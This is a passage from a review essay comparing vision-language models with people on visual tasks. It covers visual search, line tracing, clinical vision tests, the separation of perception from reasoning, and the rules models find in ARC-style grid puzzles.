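The findings on mental rotation are harder to update, because the tests differ so much in difficulty. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), nine people judged whether one character was a rotated copy of another. They answered every question correctly, taking less than three seconds on average. The non-matching pairs showed different characters, so nobody had to tell a character from its mirror image. In *Spatial-IQ* (2026), people were right only 46.4% of the time on a rotation task with quarter turns, while the models ranged from 3.5% for GLM to 40.1% for Claude. Depending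 on the test, one could cite evidence that models cannot rotate images or that they nearly match people.

### Visual search with thinking tokens

In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) used the number of thinking tokens, the tokens in a model's chain of thought, in place of a model's reaction time. The delay before a model answers depends on things like how busy the company's servers are, so it isn't comparable to a human reaction time. The most capable models in the study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which were current in June 2026, and it included GPT-4o, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for comparison. The human times come from an older public dataset of about 76,000 trials.

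In the easy search, the target was a red T among black Ts. In the hard one, it was a red T among red Ls and black Ts, so neither colour nor shape alone was enough to identify it. The displays had 4 to 32 letters. Every model found the target in the easy search every time. With 32 letters in the hard search, GPT-4o and o4-mini were guessing (50% and 54% correct). This failure looked fundamental in 2024, but two years later GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were right 98% of the time.

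The token counts resemble human search times in some respects:

| Search | People | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (colour alone) | No extra time per letter | Almost no extra tokens | Almost no extra tokens |
| Hard, target present | 9.2 ms per letter | 5.0 tokens per letter | 0.9 tokens per letter |
| Hard, target absent | 25.7 ms per letter | 2.9 tokens per letter | 0.1 tokens per letter |
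| Tilted bar among vertical bars | Easy; the tilted bar pops out | Many more tokens to rule it out | At chance when ruling it out |

The contrast between easy and hard searches is the clearest humanlike pattern. Wick also blurred the displays to check whether the hard search took extra tokens because the small letters were difficult to make out. Mild blurring didn't raise GPT-5.5's token count, so that explanation is unlikely.

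The models differed most from people when the display contained no target. People need more time per letter to conclude that a target is missing than to find one, because they have to check most of the display before ruling it out but can stop as soon as they find it. Both models showed the opposite pattern, using more tokens per letter when the target was present. Wick suggests that they don't sweep the display as people do, or that they use their tokens to confirm a target once they have found it.

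Another of Wick's experiments limits that conclusion. When the task was to find a black T among black Ls, GPT-5.5 used 12.5 more tokens for each additional letter if the target was absent and 3.8 more if it was present. People show the same order, and the model's ratio of 3.3 to 1 is close to the human ratio of 2.8 to 1 in the coloured search. The reversal may therefore be specific to the coloured displays.

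The result with bars is more likely to reflect a real difference between people and the models, since people easily find a tilted bar among vertical ones and both models struggled to confirm that there was none. But the question contained the word "tilted" in one condition and "vertical" in the other, so the wording may have contributed to the result.

Wick treats another experiment as a divergence because the models counted Ts among Ls almost perfectly, while Wick expected people to miss some. The case for this is weak. No people took the test, and no display had more than four Ts, which a person with time to look would surely count correctly too.

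Token counts can only partly stand in for reaction times. Models don't seem to write more just because a picture is busier. In the easy search, where colour gave the target away, they used almost no more tokens for 32 letters than for four. The main problem is that a person's reaction time includes everything between seeing the display and pressing the key, while a token count leaves out the computation behind each token. Claude Opus 4.8 typically wrote about five tokens in the hard search and still got nearly everything right. We can't tell from this low count whether it searched in parallel, searched in some other way, or had the answer before it wrote anything. Developers' choices in training also affect how much a model writes.

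GPT-5.5's slopes show that it writes more on the kinds of search that take people longer, but not that it looks at the letters one at a time.

### Comparing, jumping and following a line

Berman and Deng (2025), in *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, tested three skills that require evidence from different parts of an image:

- **Comparing.** The model sees an object built from a few shapes and has to say whether the same object appears in a second picture, where the whole object may have moved or turned.
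- **Jumping search.** Each shape in a grid carries a label naming another shape. The model starts at, say, the blue square, follows the labels for two to four steps and reports the colour it ends on.
- **Contour following.** The model follows a wire across a circuit diagram and names the component at the other end.

The tests ran in April and May 2025 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o4-mini and several open models, with o3 added for the main version of each test. The human baseline came from a single evaluator, who scored 100% on the first two tasks and 99.5% on the third. One person is a small sample, but the tasks are so easy that testing more people would probably not have changed the baseline much.

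No model did significantly better than guessing at the main comparison task. In the jumping search, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did far better than chance, but they failed to notice when a mistake had led them to a label for a shape that wasn't in the grid. A person would take that as a sign to go back. When all the wires had the same colour, the best model followed them correctly 27% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing. Almost every model improved when each wire had its own colour, presumably because it could match the colours at the two ends without following the wire.

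Berman and Deng also looked for signs that the models were following the wires. Someone who follows a wire can go wrong at each crossing, so each crossing should lower the odds of a correct answer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on wires of one colour, each extra crossing multiplied the odds by about 0.59 (a change of −0.53 in log-odds). One more crossing would reduce an accuracy of 27% to about 18%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini also did worse with more crossings, while most weaker models showed no clear effect. Berman and Deng say they cannot tell from their data whether the three stronger models were tracing the wires badly or had a better way of guessing.

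The later conference version of *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* reports the same overall failure for newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) extended the wire task and tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They removed all crossings, put coloured dots along the wires and asked the models to list the dots in order. Gemini 3 Flash got 76.7% of the wires right, GPT-5.4 51.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 12.5%. Jumps to a neighbouring wire made up 40 to 54% of each model's errors.

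Hong and colleagues then designed a test that varies only how tightly a spiral winds. Each image shows one spiral line with eight coloured dots. The line's length stays the same, but tighter winding brings neighbouring turns closer together. Human accuracy fell from 100% on the loosest spirals to 98.6% on the tightest. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 20.3%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 96.0% to 48.3%. Doubling the image resolution made little difference.

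Letting the models reason first added 55.5 percentage points to GPT-5.4's score on the tightest spirals, but it helped most of the other models only a little. GPT-5.4 used about 500 reasoning tokens on a loose spiral and 3,400 on a tight one. Its reasoning listed the dots along the line on loose spirals, but on tight ones it worked from the geometry, dividing the spiral into rings and estimating which dots belonged to each. People also slow down when lines run close together, but they keep following the line.

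This is the best evidence from 2026 for the serial hypothesis. When asked, the models could describe the right procedure in much the same terms as the researchers' instructions, but giving them those instructions barely helped. It is unclear how far the result holds for the newest models. GPT-6 Astra solved most of the line-tracing questions in HumanSightBench, but nobody has published its results on the spirals.

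### Tests designed for patients

Neurologists also use controlled tasks to find out how a stroke or other injury has affected someone's vision. In *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 51 tests, 29 from clinical and research batteries and 22 from a set based on classic experiments. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026, but the testing took place between August and November 2024, so the models are now about two years old.

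Clinicians count a score as a deficit when it is more than two standard deviations below the average for healthy adults. By that rule, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each had deficits on 18 of the 50 tests with suitable norms, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had deficits on 16. If scores followed a bell curve, a healthy adult would score that low on about one test in 50.

The three models had much the same weaknesses. They named objects from outlines and silhouettes slightly better than people did, but they did badly at comparing the lengths of lines, matching unfamiliar blobs and reading overlapping letters. In the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study*, Storrs says that a person with these results would probably be diagnosed with visual form agnosia, a difficulty in interpreting shapes. People with that condition usually have trouble recognising objects too, and patients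 who can recognise objects but not simple shapes are extremely rare.

The number of deficits is less reliable than the overall pattern. On tests where nearly all healthy people get full marks, the standard deviation is tiny, so a small shortfall is enough to count as a "deficit". One of the batteries has only five questions per test, so each mistake lowers the score by 20 percentage points. Also, most of the object recognition tests asked for a name, while most of the simpler vision tests asked for a comparison. The results may be partly due to the models being better at naming things than at comparing them, whatever the level of vision involved.

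### Falling blocks and other people's intentions

In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to reasoning about what a picture shows. They tested the oldest models in this group of studies: GPT-4V from 2023, Claude 3 Opus from early 2024, and three small open models (Fuyu, Otter and LLaMA-Adapter V2).

In the intuitive physics test, the models judged whether towers of wooden blocks would stay up. People were right only 65.6% of the time, and GPT-4V was slightly better than chance. GPT-4V was the only model whose answers tracked people's at all. Its answers explained about 7% of the variation in people's judgements, compared with 35% for the average of other people's answers.

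The tests of causal reasoning asked how many blocks would fall if one were removed, and whether a ball would have gone through a gate if another ball had not hit it. GPT-4V and Fuyu came close to people on the question about falling blocks. But Fuyu and Claude 3 Opus answered 100 out of 100 every time they were asked how responsible a particular block was for a tower's stability. GPT-4V also answered 100 every time it was asked what would have happened without the collision.

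In one test of intuitive psychology, people and models judged whether a blue figure pushing boxes around was helping or hindering a red figure trying to reach a star. People agreed closely with one another, and their agreement accounted for 86% of the variation in their answers. The best positive match between any model and people accounted for under 4%, and Claude 3 Opus tended to say the opposite of what people said.

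These results are weak evidence about how models reason. Claude 3 Opus, the best at counting blocks in the towers, was off by more than one on average, and both of the larger models made mistakes when counting one to three boxes. A model that doesn't see where the boxes are can't work out what someone is doing with them. The models also had almost no room to reason. In the psychology tasks, GPT-4V could write only one token and Claude 3 Opus no more than six, while today's models write thousands. Humanity's Sixth Sense is a much better guide to current models, and people still far outperform the models in it.

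### Whether the difference will last

A defender of the models can reply that these experiments tested early versions without the right tools. Tangtartharakul and Storrs themselves suggest that the cause lies in training. Internet captions often name objects but seldom give the exact length or position of a line, so training on captions does little to teach a model about these properties. People learn about them by moving around in the world.

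The results from 2026 support this reply. GPT-5.5 easily does visual searches that GPT-4o failed. Broadly similar systems differ widely in how many dots they can count, from 3 to 150, which would be strange if the general design set the limit. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tests whether models group marks on a page as people do, and attributes the differences between models to how developers trained them, not to their size or accuracy. Most models did not, but when grouping by shape, the best commercial ones agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another.

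Some evidence points the other way. Written reasoning and image tools both did little to help models with overlapping shapes. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, larger models were not much better at following spirals. But those experiments compared models trained in similar ways, so they don't show that different training would fail.

The reply is stronger against the claim that models cannot do these tasks than against the claim that they do them differently from people. A model that calls a tool to turn a letter upright gets the right answer without mentally rotating anything, and GPT-5.4's calculations about rings sometimes give the right order of dots without following the line. Models that use such methods can match people's scores and still fail on different pictures from those that confuse people.

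A direct test would be to train a model to trace spirals and then try it on tangled cables or metro maps. If the skill carried over, the model's earlier failure was probably due to a gap in training, but if the model improved only on spirals, it would have learned another shortcut. None of these studies trained a model this way, although Jia and colleagues propose a similar next step for counting, which is to see whether a model can learn to carry out the routine without their tools.

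## Whether the failures lie in seeing or in reasoning

When GPT-5.4 lists the dots on a tightly wound spiral in the wrong order, it may have failed to see where the line goes, or it may have seen the line and then lost track of it. According to the common claim that multimodal models see well but reason differently from people, most failures come from reasoning. The rival account is that the models draw sensible conclusions from an image they have misperceived.

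A wrong answer can come from a failure in seeing or in reasoning, so researchers have to test the two steps separately. They can ask the model what an image shows and then what follows from it. They can replace the image with an accurate description, so that the model only has to reason. They can also bypass the language model and check whether the needed information can be read directly from the vision encoder.

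All of this assumes that seeing and reasoning are separate inside a model, which is only partly true. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, studied attention heads, the small units in each layer that control which tokens draw on which others. In six open models, visual recognition and inference relied on largely different sets of heads, though some heads served several functions. Disabling the heads used for one function harmed that function more than another.

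### Asking what an image shows and what it means

For *Visual Room 2.0*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 350 images from Reddit forums for sad, happy, humorous and sarcastic posts, and wrote six questions about each. Three questions test perception, from identifying an object's colour to describing the whole scene. The other three test what the researchers call cognition, including matching a text to the image and inferring causes and intentions. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 79.1% on perception and 71.1% on cognition. In one case, GPT-5 recognised a dog's cheerful expression and the joyful tone of the dialogue but missed the sadness that the events implied.

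The size of the gap depends on what counts as perception. Models did better on the easiest cognition questions (82.3%) than on the hardest perception questions (69.0%), which were also the only questions they had to answer in their own words. Li and colleagues report no human scores either. People also find it harder to infer someone's intentions than to name a colour, so they might show a similar 8-point gap.

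A second analysis tested whether models fail at cognition because they misperceive the image. If so, they should do better at cognition on images where they got every perception question right. Average cognition accuracy rose only from 71.1% to 71.4% on those images. Li and colleagues conclude that perception and cognition are functionally independent.

This is evidence against the view that the failures come from bad seeing, but it is weaker than it seems. It is more likely that the perception questions were about the wrong details than that perception and cognition are independent. A model can get the colour of a jacket right and still misread the face that the joke depends on. The group also found that most models did better on cognition when they answered the questions in one conversation, starting with the simplest, in some cases by as much as 15% at the highest level. This also suggests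 that perception and cognition are connected.

Li and colleagues present the benchmark as a test of their "Visual Room" argument, which adapts the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined someone in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, and concluded that manipulating symbols according to rules is not enough for understanding. In the visual version, the person in the room uses manuals to describe images and judge whether they are sarcastic.

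Searle argues that right answers don't prove understanding, because the person in his Chinese room gives right answers without understanding Chinese. Even a perfect benchmark score would not affect that argument. Nor is the argument needed to explain the wrong answers the benchmark counts, since a model that scores 61% on the hardest questions may simply be bad at them.

### Replacing the image with words

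Weng, Webb and colleagues (2025), in *Caption This, Reason That*, used pictures simple enough to describe completely. Each object belonged to one of eight everyday categories and stood in a corner of a plain frame. Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 44.3% of the questions that required perceiving where an object was. When the researchers replaced the pictures with correct captions, its accuracy rose to 99.3%, so the model could evidently do the reasoning.

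A further test weakens the apparent support for the bad-seeing account. The researchers had the model write the captions itself, in a separate conversation, and then answer from those captions without the pictures. Its accuracy was 73.0%. The model had received no new information, so it must have been able to extract locations that it failed to use when answering directly. Putting the pictures back alongside its captions reduced the gain from 29 points to 10. Weng and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is in bringing visual information into the reasoning.

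Their conclusion explains only about half of the failure on this task. Correct captions added 55 points, while the model's own captions added 29. The 26-point difference is presumably due to the model's captions putting objects in the wrong corner. The instruction to write down each object's location may also have helped by telling the model what to look for.

The method works only when words can describe everything that matters. A description of tangled wires, for example, would either leave out their paths or give away the answer.

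Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, made the substitution in both directions. They took the questions that a model had got wrong and gave it descriptions of the images by two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Errors that disappeared counted as recoverable through better perception. Then they gave the weaker model's own description to the stronger models and let them do the reasoning. Errors that disappeared this way counted as recoverable through better reasoning. They tested four open models on 17 benchmarks, with 200 questions from each. These are some of the results:

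| Benchmark | Model | Errors recovered by better perception | Errors recovered by better reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics with pictures) | Qwen3-VL-2B | 24% | 9% |
| MathVista | Gemma-3-27B | 18% | 9% |
| MMMU (university-level questions) | Qwen3-VL-2B | 41% | 64% |
| MMMU | Gemma-3-27B | 47% | 54% |
| MME (a broad mix of visual tasks) | Qwen3-VL-2B | 55% | 70% |
| MME | Gemma-3-27B | 79% | 51% |

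The two percentages can add up to more than 100 because some errors disappeared with either better perception or better reasoning. On MathVista, which people usually regard as a test of reasoning, better perception fixed at least twice as many errors as better reasoning did for all four models. On MME, which of the two fixed more errors depended on the model.

The procedure is biased towards attributing failures to perception. A model got credit on the perception test if it succeeded with either of the two descriptions, with or without the original image, so it had up to four chances, and some successes would have been luck. The reasoning test allowed only two chances, and a success counted only if the stronger model could also answer from the image itself. Small leads for perception failures therefore mean little, but the MMMU results are more convincing because they show more reasoning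 failures despite this bias.

Yang and colleagues also had the four models answer from their own descriptions, as Weng and colleagues did. Average accuracy fell by 0.1 to 3.4 points, depending on the model. So describing the picture first does not generally fix the failures, at least when the description is written without access to the question.

### When written reasoning makes things worse

Some failures occur only when a model has to see and reason together. *Compose and Fuse* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on logic problems such as "Bob is curious. Curious people are purple. What colour is Bob?" The rules always came as text, while the facts came as text, speech or a simple diagram. When a problem needed three facts, the models averaged 94.6% with all three in text, 82.4% with all three in speech and 73.2% with all three in diagrams. They averaged 52.0%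 when each fact came in a different form.

Errors in seeing can't explain that last figure, because replacing two of the diagrams with text and speech should have made the problem easier. In a simpler version, where only one fact mattered, asking the models to list all the facts before reasoning greatly improved their accuracy. But the diagrams consisted of labelled boxes and arrows, so the models mostly had to read a few printed words. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how models combine sources than of how they interpret photographs.

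Listing the facts and then reasoning is a simple chain of thought, so one might expect written reasoning to help with images generally. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, compared direct answers with step-by-step answers from 14 models, including GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3. On average, reasoning in steps:

- raised accuracy by 6.1% in mathematics, 4.9% on questions about several images and 2.9% in science;
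- lowered it by 4.8% in counting objects, 4.6% in locating a described object and 3.3% on questions that combine an image with general knowledge.

Jin and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning steps distract models from tasks that mainly require looking at the image. They divided the chains of thought of several models into ten equal parts and marked expressions of doubt about the reasoning or the image. Doubts about the reasoning peaked around the middle, while doubts about the image, such as a remark about double-checking it, became steadily rarer as the chains went on. The models' attention also shifted from the visual tokens to the text they had already written.

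When the researchers then covered crucial parts of the images with a mosaic, the models expressed more doubt but still seldom declined to answer. This is worse than an ordinary mistake for someone using a model to check documents or labels, because the written doubts make the model seem careful but have little effect on whether it answers.

The harm from reasoning probably doesn't extend to all newer models. In Budny and colleagues' experiments, written reasoning greatly improved the counting of separate shapes, and in Hong and colleagues' experiments, it greatly improved GPT-5.4's answers on tight spirals. But Li and colleagues found that the "thinking" versions in the Qwen3-VL family were on average 1.6% worse at perception and about 0.5% worse at cognition. Written reasoning seems to help when a model can put the relevant parts of the picture into words, and when its developers have trained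 it to do so.

Training may also widen the gap between seeing and reasoning. Yang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, helped less on benchmarks where better perception could have fixed more of the errors. A wrong answer gets the same reward whether the model misread the picture or reasoned badly.

### Reading the encoder directly

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared the information in vision encoders with the answers whole models give. In one task, the first image has a dot on some point, such as an animal's left leg, and the second has four dots labelled A to D. The question is which of the four dots marks the matching point.

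To get an answer from the encoder alone, they took its list of numbers for the patch under the first dot, f, and compared it with the lists for the patches under the four options, g₁ to g₄. The measure was cosine similarity:

cos(f, gⱼ) = (f · gⱼ) / (|f| |gⱼ|)

This is highest when two lists point in the same direction, and the option with the highest value is the encoder's answer. No language model is involved, and this task needs no extra training. Fu and colleagues then gave the same question to a multimodal model built on that encoder. Its developers had kept the encoder unchanged during training, so both tests used exactly the same visual information. The results for models built on an encoder called DINOv2 include these:

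| Task | Encoder alone | Whole model | Whole model with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point in two views of one scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match a part across similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Say which of two objects is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |

On the matching tasks, where guessing gives 25%, the whole model would have done no worse without the image. The pattern of its answers, such as how often it chose each letter, was also much the same as with a blank image. The encoder and the whole model are compared less evenly on judging distance, because the encoder needed an extra trained component to estimate depth.

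These results suggest a third account, in which the encoder captures the information and the language model could reason with it, but the information gets lost between the two. To find where, Fu and colleagues repeated the readout after the module that connects the encoder to the language model, and again at each layer of the language model. Most of the information survived until the last layer. They also trained the encoder, the connecting module and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Training the language model helped most on most tasks. So the information does reach the language model, which then fails to use it.

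One good objection to this method is that the researchers tell the readout exactly where the dots are, while the model has to find them. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) measured how much this matters, using squiggles that models had to match between two images. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 41% of the time, and a readout at the marked locations was right 100% of the time. The squiggles were exact copies, so this readout only had to recognise identical pixels. A fairer readout, which used only the position in the sequence from which the model produces its answer, reached 64%. More than half of the 59-point gap between the model and the first readout was therefore due to the method.

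The remaining gap has different causes in different tasks. With the squiggles, the result of the comparison reached the answer position but had no effect on the answer. With photographs of different animals or objects of the same kind, the matching information was present in the visual tokens but never reached the answer position.

Zhang then trained only the parameters that determine where a few attention heads attend, which are 0.02% of the model's total. Accuracy on the photographs rose by 25 to 28 points. This is the strongest evidence for the third account, since such a small change could hardly have taught the model to see or to reason.

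*VLMs Need Words* (2026) proposes that models lose visual details that have no name, which would fit the earlier finding that colours and printed numbers help models count. Zhang found that nameable shapes were easier to match than squiggles, but the gap between the fairer readout and the model's answers was about the same for both, so the lack of a name doesn't explain the loss.

Models can also get answers right without using the information in the image. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blurred the images in twelve benchmarks step by step. A substantial share of the answers never changed, even under the heaviest blur, and still counted as correct. A good score on such questions is weak evidence that a model would notice if the relevant detail changed.

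### Which tasks favour which account

The bad-seeing explanation fits best when the task depends on fine detail. Qwen3.8 miscounted the stripes on the shoe but counted them correctly when given a larger image. But the right size depends on the task. In *SemVink* (2025), models missed content hidden in a full-size picture and found it when the picture was shrunk, apparently because the background details no longer drew their attention. In both cases, the models reasoned well enough once they had a suitable image.

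Failures on spatial arrangement are harder to attribute to either seeing or reasoning. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that encoders capture arrangement poorly, which supports the view that the failure lies in seeing. The same paper found that models failed to name fine-grained categories even though the encoder had the information. But a readout can miss spatial information that an encoder holds, as *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) warns about its own tests of 14 encoders. Those tests averaged an encoder's output over the image, which can hide where things are.

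A weak vision encoder doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) reduced how much information each image patch carried about its surroundings, and the language model largely made up for the loss.

The third account best explains failures to match points, judge slopes and count small shapes. In *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), a simple readout of the visual tokens accounted for 83% of the variation in a surface's physical slant, although the models couldn't report the slant reliably. *ResVision* recovered the right count from the model's visual tokens when the model itself had miscounted.

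Models may fail to recall facts about something in a picture for a related reason. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, in *Too Late to Recall*, argue that a model must identify the thing before it can retrieve facts about it. If recognition finishes too deep in the network, the layers that normally retrieve facts have already run.

Judging by the MMMU results, the weakness on university-level questions is more likely to be reasoning than seeing. On grid puzzles, a model can fail at either step, since it can find the right rule and still produce the wrong grid.

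Failures on questions about people's intentions are the hardest to attribute to either seeing or reasoning. Models do much worse than people on these questions, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that naming what is visible isn't enough to answer them. But Claude Opus 5 did much better on Guo and colleagues' questions when it could inspect the material over many steps, so some of its errors probably came from not looking closely enough. Replacing each scene with a description written by a person would help to tell the two causes apart, if the writer could describe a meaningful glance without explaining what it meant.

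## What rules models and people find in grid puzzles

Researchers who ask for the rule behind an answer often use puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. Grids can have up to 30 by 30 cells, each in one of ten colours. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and the answer counts only if every cell is right.

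Chollet wanted to test reasoning without specialist knowledge, so the rules use ideas that he considered close to innate, such as objects, numbers and simple geometry. ConceptARC, which Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell built in 2023, is a simpler set in the same format. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids per puzzle, for a total of 480 tasks.

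### Four rules for one puzzle

In one ConceptARC puzzle, each grid contains several coloured objects, and the top and bottom ones disappear. Beger and colleagues collected these four rules for it:

- A person wrote that one should keep the grid the same size and remove only the top object and the bottom object.
- Claude Sonnet 4 removed the topmost and bottommost coloured regions and kept everything in between.
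- Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes from smallest to largest, settled ties by the number that stands for each colour, and removed the first two.
- OpenAI's o3 removed every object of the smallest size.

The person and Claude found the intended rule, the general idea the puzzle's designers had in mind. Gemini's unintended rule fits all the examples, but only because the top and bottom objects happened to come first in its order. o3's rule is incorrect because it doesn't fit all the examples.

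Gemini could sort by colour number because it received the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. The numbering is arbitrary, and a person looking at coloured squares never sees it.

Suppose a new grid has a large red object at the top, a small blue one in the middle and a medium-sized green one at the bottom. The intended rule leaves the blue object, while Gemini's rule leaves only the red one. Gemini's rule also led to a wrong answer on the puzzle's real test grid.

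Other unintended rules also give the right answer. One puzzle shows a line of coloured cells and asks for the colour in the middle. Claude took the colours that appeared least often, put their numbers in order and chose the second, which happened to be correct. Another puzzle concerns the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This often works, since a covered shape loses some of its cells, but it could fail if the top shape were a hollow frame.

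### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues gave all 480 tasks to the three models, all from 2025. They presented the grids as text or as images, and either let the models run Python code or told them not to. The models had one attempt at each task and had to return both a rule and a grid of numbers. The human results come from the original ConceptARC study's unpublished data. In that study, online participants saw the puzzles as images and drew their answers with an editing tool.

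These are the percentages of correct grids, with a medium allowance of reasoning for the models:

| Solver | Text | Text with Python | Images | Images with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | – | – | 73.0 | – |

Given the puzzles as text, o3 did slightly better on average than people did with images, but the results differed widely between concepts. With Python, o3 scored 80% on counting puzzles, compared with 61% for people, but 47% on puzzles about removing stray cells from a pattern, compared with 89% for people.

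One team member then classified each rule as intended, unintended or incorrect, and a second checked the classification. In a separate test, four members independently classified 192 rules, and pairs of members agreed on an average of 84.8% of them.

In the text runs with Python, about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The share was about the same for Gemini and 19% for Claude, compared with about 7% for people. Without Python, o3's share was 32%.

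Unintended rules also worked less often. Beger and colleagues' published percentages imply that o3's grid was right 96% of the time when its rule was intended, but only 55% when its rule was unintended. Harder puzzles may explain some of this difference, since they could make both unintended rules and mistakes more likely.

### Intended rules behind wrong answers

On images, all three models gave the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. For o3, the figures were 40.0% and 29.2% of tasks. The next table shows both measures as percentages of all tasks in the runs with Python. The rule figures for text are calculated from the published breakdown.

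| Model | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 57 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 57 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

Accuracy on text therefore overstated the competence of o3 and Gemini, which found the intended rule less often than they produced the correct grid. Claude did both about equally often. On images, accuracy understated the competence of all three models, which found the rule more often than they produced the correct grid.

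The models' main difficulty with images seems to be reading and reproducing the grid. When o3 gave an intended rule for a puzzle shown as images, the grid it produced was right about half the time, compared with 96% on text. Beger and colleagues found visual mistakes, such as wrong grid dimensions or misplaced objects, in 49% of the o3 answers they could assess and 77% of Gemini's. Without Python, more reasoning didn't help o3, which scored 6.7% with a low reasoning allowance and 5.6% with a medium one. Python helped a lot, probably because o3 could use image-processing software to find the cells.

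Images also made the models worse at finding the rule. Claude gave the intended rule for 57% of tasks in text form but only 14% in image form. Misreading could explain much of this drop too, since a model can hardly find the rule in examples it has misread.

These findings all rely on the rules that models state. The stated rule matched the model's own grid in over 90% of the cases the team checked, but this doesn't prove that the model used the rule to produce the grid.

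### How fair the comparison with people is

About 19% of people's correct answers came with no rule or with one too unclear to classify. Leaving these answers out raises people's share of unintended and incorrect rules from 7% to 9%. If all the missing or unclear rules had been unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but the exact size of the gap between people and o3 is uncertain because of these answers.

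The original study also collected no rules from people whose grids were wrong. People are known to have found the intended rule in 54% of all attempts, slightly less than o3's 57% on text. The true human figure must be higher, because some of the unclassified rules and some of those behind wrong grids were surely intended. The evidence that people rely on intended rules more than models do is therefore strongest for correct answers.

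A second problem is that people saw only images. With grids of digits, they might have used number patterns too. Beger and colleagues accept this and say that nobody has tested it. They argue that a high score on text doesn't justify concluding that a model reasons with humanlike abstractions, and this argument doesn't depend on how people would do with digits.

The digits probably aren't the only cause of unintended rules. When o3 was given images, 30% of its correct answers still came with an unintended or incorrect rule, although it may have used Python to turn the images back into numbers. Among correct answers, people's rules were more likely than the models' rules from the text runs to mention objects and shapes, and less likely to mention cells, rows and values.

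In a small follow-up, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in the puzzles with symbols such as "&" and "@". The puzzles were otherwise unchanged, but GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79% to 65% on the original ARC and from 23% to 15% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. They take this drop as a sign that training on ARC puzzles has made the model dependent on the usual digits. Another possibility is that grids of punctuation are harder for language models to process.

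The main study used one benchmark and a single attempt per task. When the team ran 48 tasks three times as text, each model's rule received the same classification all three times in only about 55% of cases. The study's percentages therefore describe tendencies and don't show that a model has a fixed method for a given puzzle.

Beger and colleagues don't consider an unintended rule a mistake, since it fits the examples as well as the intended rule does. They call it a mismatch with human abstractions. But the mismatch makes a model's failures harder to predict. For example, someone who assumes that Gemini removes the top and bottom objects has no reason to expect trouble when their sizes change. If they knew its real rule, they could design a grid on which it fails.

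### Newer models and pictures of grids

Newer models have nearly solved the text versions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC competitions, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 on its *Results* leaderboard at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 (the original ARC, renamed) and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 98.5% and 93.8%. The two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

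ARC Prize usually presents the grids as digits, so these scores are weak evidence about vision. The leaderboard has no separate column for images, and there don't seem to be any published image-only scores for these models.

The closest recent comparison is by Chen, Wang and Wang (2026), in *ARCANA*. They wrote 200 grid puzzles based on everyday things and physical processes, such as melting ice or candles burning down on a cake. People got 58.4% right with one try each. The models had three tries with each type of prompt:

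| Model | Text prompt | Prompt with images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38.3% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.9% | 18.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.2% | 5.7% |

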